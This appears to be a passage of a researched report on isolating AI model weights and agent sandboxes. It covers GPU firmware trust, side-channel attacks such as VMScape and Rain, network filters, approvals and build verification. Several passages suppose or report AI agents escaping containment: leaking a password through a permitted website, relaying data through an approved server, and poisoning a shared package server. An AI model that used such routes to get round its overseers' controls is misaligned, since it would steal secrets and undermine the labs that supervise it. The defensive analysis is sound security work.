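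NVIDIA's GPUs have a control processor, the GPU System Processor (GSP), which does much of the setup and management that a driver would otherwise do. According to NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*, the GSP's firmware comes with the driver and runs by default on every GPU that supports it. When NVIDIA released the firmware for use with open-source drivers, the files totaled 62MB (Phoronix, *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*), though each GPU needs only some of them.

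Nova, a GPU driver written in Rust, seems to be about 900 times smaller than AMD's driver, partly because it is unfinished. According to slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, it could start the control processor on two generations of GPU, but support for Hopper and Blackwell, which many AI data centres use, was still in progress. The developers eventually want Nova to do everything NVIDIA's own open driver does.

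Nova is also small because much of the complexity is in the firmware. Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver* explains that most of the hardware details that an older driver had to handle are now inside the firmware. Counting only the driver's lines leaves out that complexity.

Moving code into firmware can still improve security, depending on what the policy is meant to protect. It helps protect the host's kernel, because the firmware runs on a separate processor and an IOMMU can limit which memory it reaches. A mistake in the firmware is therefore less dangerous to the kernel than the same mistake in a kernel driver. Moving the code does little to protect the weights, because the firmware controls the GPU that holds them.

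Designers can also move driver code into unprivileged programs. *Glider* turned most of a GPU driver into a library that each application runs for itself, and kept only a small part in the kernel. This reduced the attack surface of the trusted part by 84% on a Radeon GPU and 90% on an Intel one, with performance at least competitive with the original driver. The baseline for these reductions was the original driver with as much code for other GPUs removed as its developers could manage. The result is from 2014, so it is only weak evidence about today's AI accelerators, which rely much more on firmware.

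### What outsiders can check

Researchers can read NVIDIA's open kernel driver, but not the firmware it talks to. To work out how the H100's protections operate, Gu and colleagues had to record messages between the driver and the GPU and compare them with NVIDIA's patents. They could not establish which of two security processors on the GPU produces attestation reports. An NVIDIA talk names one, and the patents name the other.

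Gu and colleagues argue that this uncertainty does not affect security, since both processors are trusted. But it shows how far outsiders are from being able to review the code. Data also travels between the main processor and the GPU by several routes, each with its own format and protection. NVIDIA added the protections to older components so that existing programs would keep working. Gu and colleagues say this made the system more complicated and increased its attack surface.

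The GPU does check where its firmware came from. Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the main steps:

1. The driver gives a security processor on the GPU the location of the first piece of firmware, with a cryptographic fingerprint and a signature.
2. The security processor checks the signature.
3. If the check succeeds, it starts the firmware. Otherwise, the firmware does not run.

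Signature checks stop an intruder from installing their own firmware, but signed firmware can still contain mistakes. Buyers can ask for source code or an outside audit, but the Foundation for American Innovation notes that they have little bargaining power because so few companies make this hardware. Smaller firmware would be easier to audit, but only the manufacturer can shrink it.

### Why AI servers stay on Linux

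Replacing Linux on a GPU server requires a GPU driver for the new system. NVIDIA supplies its open driver as Linux kernel modules. According to its documentation, Blackwell and later GPUs work only with these modules, and confidential computing also requires them.

The source code is public, so engineers could adapt it for another kernel, but they would have to keep adapting it. According to Phoronix, NVIDIA does not keep the interface between its driver and firmware stable, so a new version of one can require a new version of the other. A team with its own driver could delay firmware updates, but that would also delay any security fixes they contain.

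HongMeng's engineers reused Linux drivers because rewriting them would have taken too long, and a driver for an AI accelerator is probably much harder to write than most. It is therefore more realistic to keep the Linux driver and confine it in a virtual machine, as LionsOS can.

### Giving a guest its own GPU

A hypervisor can give a whole GPU to one guest, which is called pass-through. The guest's driver then controls the GPU directly, so the host no longer needs a driver for it.

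If the policy is that the guest must not reach the host, pass-through removes the GPU driver from the TCB. The host still depends on the IOMMU, and on the GPU to reject tampered firmware and clear its memory before another guest uses it.

If the model weights inside the guest must stay secret, the driver and the guest's kernel both stay in the TCB. Gu and colleagues point out that the guest fully controls the GPU's configuration and holds all the sensitive data before sending it to the GPU. An attacker who takes over the guest therefore defeats the GPU's protections, even if the hypervisor and the GPU work perfectly.

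An AI company can reduce this risk by running all agents' code in separate guests that have no GPU and exchange only text with the model. The guest that holds the weights then needs only the inference program, the GPU driver and a kernel trimmed to support them. A small TCB makes this separation more useful, because an attacker who sends malicious text to that guest has less code to exploit there.

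### Leaks through the processor itself

Two programs that share a processor can affect each other even if neither can read the other's memory. Processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and starting on them early. If a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work can leave traces in a cache. Another program may be able to detect those traces by timing its own memory accesses and use them to work out secret data. This is a side channel, a leak through timing or shared hardware rather than an intended interface.

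In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack of this kind that starts inside a virtual machine. Processors base their guesses on records of what programs did earlier, and the researchers found that a guest could influence the guesses made while the host ran its VMM. According to SecurityWeek's *VMScape*, they read the memory of an unmodified QEMU process at 32 bytes per second, and found and copied a disk-encryption key in about 18 minutes.

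At that speed, copying a terabyte of weights would take about 1,000 years. As with PwnEscape, the bigger danger is to keys. A thief who got the key to an operator's encrypted disks this way, and stole the encrypted files separately, could decrypt the weights.

The attack worked with default settings on AMD's Zen 4 processors. *VMSCAPE*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, lists AMD's whole Zen series and several generations of Intel processors as vulnerable. According to the same page, the flaw can matter even if the VMM holds no secrets, because an ordinary program inside a guest may be able to use the VMM to attack the guest's own kernel.

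Kaspersky, a security company, considers a real-world VMScape attack on modern servers unlikely, partly because AMD's memory encryption gives some extra protection. But the encryption only helps operators who use it.

### The cost of the fix

Linux now makes the processor clear the relevant records after it has run a guest and before it returns to the VMM. The researchers say this has a "minimal performance impact in common scenarios", in an abstract reprinted by Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*.

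The overhead is higher in some less common cases. In *VMSCAPE optimization for BHI variant*, Gupta (2025), an Intel engineer, measured network transfer speed between a guest and its host on a recent Intel server. The tests compared the original fix with a faster one that clears less and is sufficient only on newer Intel processors.

| Who handles the guest's packets | Largest slowdown, original fix | Largest slowdown, cheaper fix |
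|---|---|---|
| The VMM's own networking code | 12.5% | 3.7% |
| The VMM and a network bridge in the host's kernel | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Mainly the host's kernel | 4.3% | 2.2% |

Many of the individual tests showed almost no slowdown. The slowdown seems to depend on how much work the VMM does, since the processor has to clear its records only when the VMM runs.

The fix therefore conflicts with keeping the TCB small. Designers can reduce its overhead by moving packet handling into the host's kernel, but a mistake there is more dangerous, as PwnEscape showed. Systems such as LionsOS divide the work among many unprivileged processes, so similar clearing at every switch between them could add even more overhead.

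### Why a proof can miss these leaks

A proof of confidentiality like Amazon's depends on what its mathematical model lets an observer see. If the model contains only registers and memory, a wrong guess by the processor leaves no trace in the model, because the processor restores both. The proof can then be correct even though a program on the real machine can detect the difference in timing.

To cover such leaks, researchers would have to add caches, predictors and time to the model. Manufacturers do not publish all of these details.

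A small TCB can still reduce the damage, particularly if it also has access to less data. In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues combined a processor flaw from 2018 with a common pattern in KVM's code to attack real cloud servers they had rented as ordinary customers. They had the providers' permission and targeted only their own virtual machines.

On Google's cloud, one virtual machine took about 15 hours on average to obtain a web server's secret key from another. The attack succeeded in all ten runs on a server under heavy disk, memory and network load. Google paid a reward of over $150,000. On Amazon's cloud, the same method revealed only non-sensitive data about the host. Amazon had removed guests' memory from what its hypervisor can normally reach, so the hypervisor could not load the guests' secrets by mistake. Google later added a similar defence.

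Amazon's success came mainly from least privilege rather than from having fewer lines of code, though less code would also have helped. Google tried in 2020 to remove every instance of the dangerous pattern from KVM, but Hertogh and colleagues found one it had missed. The pattern is so common that no tool reliably finds every case in a large kernel, but people could check each one by hand in a core of a few thousand lines.

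The most reliable defence is to keep parties that distrust each other on separate processors. A customer can, for example, rent a whole server. An AI lab has another reason to keep weights and keys off the machines that run agents' code. Ordinary monitoring is a poor substitute, because neither Amazon's nor Google's systems detected the attacks during several months of experiments.

### Rules that permit the leak

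Suppose a lab lets a coding agent contact only one website, which hosts source code. The agent finds a password in its files and posts it in a public project on that website. The hypervisor, the kernel and the network filter have all worked as specified, but the password is now public.

In the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026, the escape was also through the network rather than the hypervisor. In its August contest, Vercel offered rewards for getting past its network filter as well as for breaking out of its microVMs.

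Operators can limit where data may go and how much may leave, and enforce both limits outside the guest. A volume limit, like the one in the draft SL5 standard, slows the theft of weights but is almost useless for a password, which is small enough to get through. It is better to keep small secrets out of the sandbox. Vercel's firewall can add a password or access key to a request after it leaves the microVM, so the agent can use the service without holding the key. A misbehaving agent could still misuse the service while it runs, but it could not steal the key.

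A small TCB makes these limits easier to enforce. If a guest's only route out is through a small filter, people can examine that filter thoroughly. A general-purpose server may also have routes for updates, monitoring, remote login and DNS lookups, and its operator has to find them all. However, even a small filter can have a poorly chosen list of permitted destinations.

Training runs have another permitted channel because they regularly save checkpoints, complete copies of the model that let engineers resume after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that these copies are portable and says existing standards do not protect them adequately. A thief with access to the checkpoint storage can steal the model without attacking the GPU or its hypervisor. The training system can encrypt each checkpoint before it leaves, which reduces the problem to protecting the key.

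### Services that both sides may use

Any server that a sandbox is allowed to contact can become a way out. Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the security startup AIR had found a way to get data out of Vercel's sandbox through an approved server, which forwarded the data to an unapproved one. AIR had no evidence that anyone had used this in a real attack. Vercel told AIR that it needed time to find a fix.

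The sandbox never contacted the unapproved server, so only permitted traffic reached its filter. If the policy forbids any secret from leaving, every approved server is in the TCB, including servers that other companies run. A list of 50 approved websites could therefore enlarge the TCB far more than using a small VMM reduces it.

The risk is similar inside a company. Suppose agents' sandboxes and a training cluster download software from one package server. A malicious agent that exploits a flaw in that server could replace a package, which the training cluster would then install. This attack works even if every virtual machine isolates its guest correctly, because the sandboxes and the cluster are both allowed to use the server.

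The company can run a separate package server for each side and copy only checked packages between them, in one direction. If the two sides must share a service, that service should do one simple job. A server that only serves signed files from a fixed list needs much less code than one that lets users upload, search and build packages, so it is much easier to examine or even prove correct.

### Stolen accounts and dishonest staff

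Isolation cannot distinguish an administrator from someone who has stolen the administrator's password, so a thief can copy the weights if the administrator is allowed to. The usual defence is to require a second person to approve dangerous actions, such as exporting weights, changing the network rules or installing a new hypervisor.

Suppose a company has 20 administrators, and each has a 1% chance of losing control of their account in a given year. If any one account can export the weights, the chance that a thief gets one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If exporting them requires two accounts, the chance that thieves get at least two is about 1.7%. The benefit could be smaller, because someone who tricks one administrator may trick another in the same way, or larger, because the thief would need both accounts at the same time. Requiring two accounts also stops a single dishonest employee,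 but not two who cooperate.

Requiring a second approval works only if no administrator can switch the requirement off. On an ordinary Linux server, someone with full rights can stop the program that checks approvals, or read the weights directly from memory. That program therefore has to run where administrators cannot change it, for example in a separate virtual machine that alone holds the weights key.

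A small TCB makes it much easier to require approval for administrators' actions. A system such as Talos has no shell and accepts only a fixed set of requests, so designers have a short list of actions that might need approval. If the system had a shell, administrators could run an unlimited range of commands, and approvers would have to understand whatever they typed.

Neither approvals nor a small hypervisor would stop a technician from attaching a device to the server's memory, and this kind of attack also defeats current TEEs. Stopping it requires physical defences. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposed extending attestation to a whole data centre by combining reports from its chips with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders can verify. Regulators or customers could then check who had been near the machines as well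 as what software was running.

Many of the necessary parts exist, but Aarne said they still needed research and common standards. The plan would also add the cameras, door locks and recording software to the TCB. Outsiders could interpret the reports more easily if each one described a small program they had examined rather than a full operating system.

### Tampered builds

A company can review its source code carefully and still run different code if an attacker has altered the compiler, the build server or the finished file. Neither the review nor a proof about the source code would detect this. seL4's check of the compiled kernel against its source code addresses part of the problem, but only on some processors.

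Reproducible builds help because independent teams can compile the same source and check that their files match. The teams should use separate machines and, if possible, get their compilers from different places, since the same malicious compiler could give them identical bad files. Comparing files cannot detect malicious code in the source itself, so a second person has to review each change before the company accepts it.

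These checks are far easier for a small TCB. A few engineers can rebuild a hypervisor of 10,000 lines and read every change to it. A full Linux system combines software from many separate projects, and a single file that records when it was created can make two untampered builds differ.

Customers cannot do any of this for NVIDIA's GPU firmware because they do not have the source code. If an attacker altered the firmware before NVIDIA signed it, the GPU would accept the signature and start the firmware as usual. Customers could compare the firmware's fingerprint with a public list. A match would show that they had received the same file as everyone else, which would rule out a special version aimed at one AI lab but not a back door sent to every customer.
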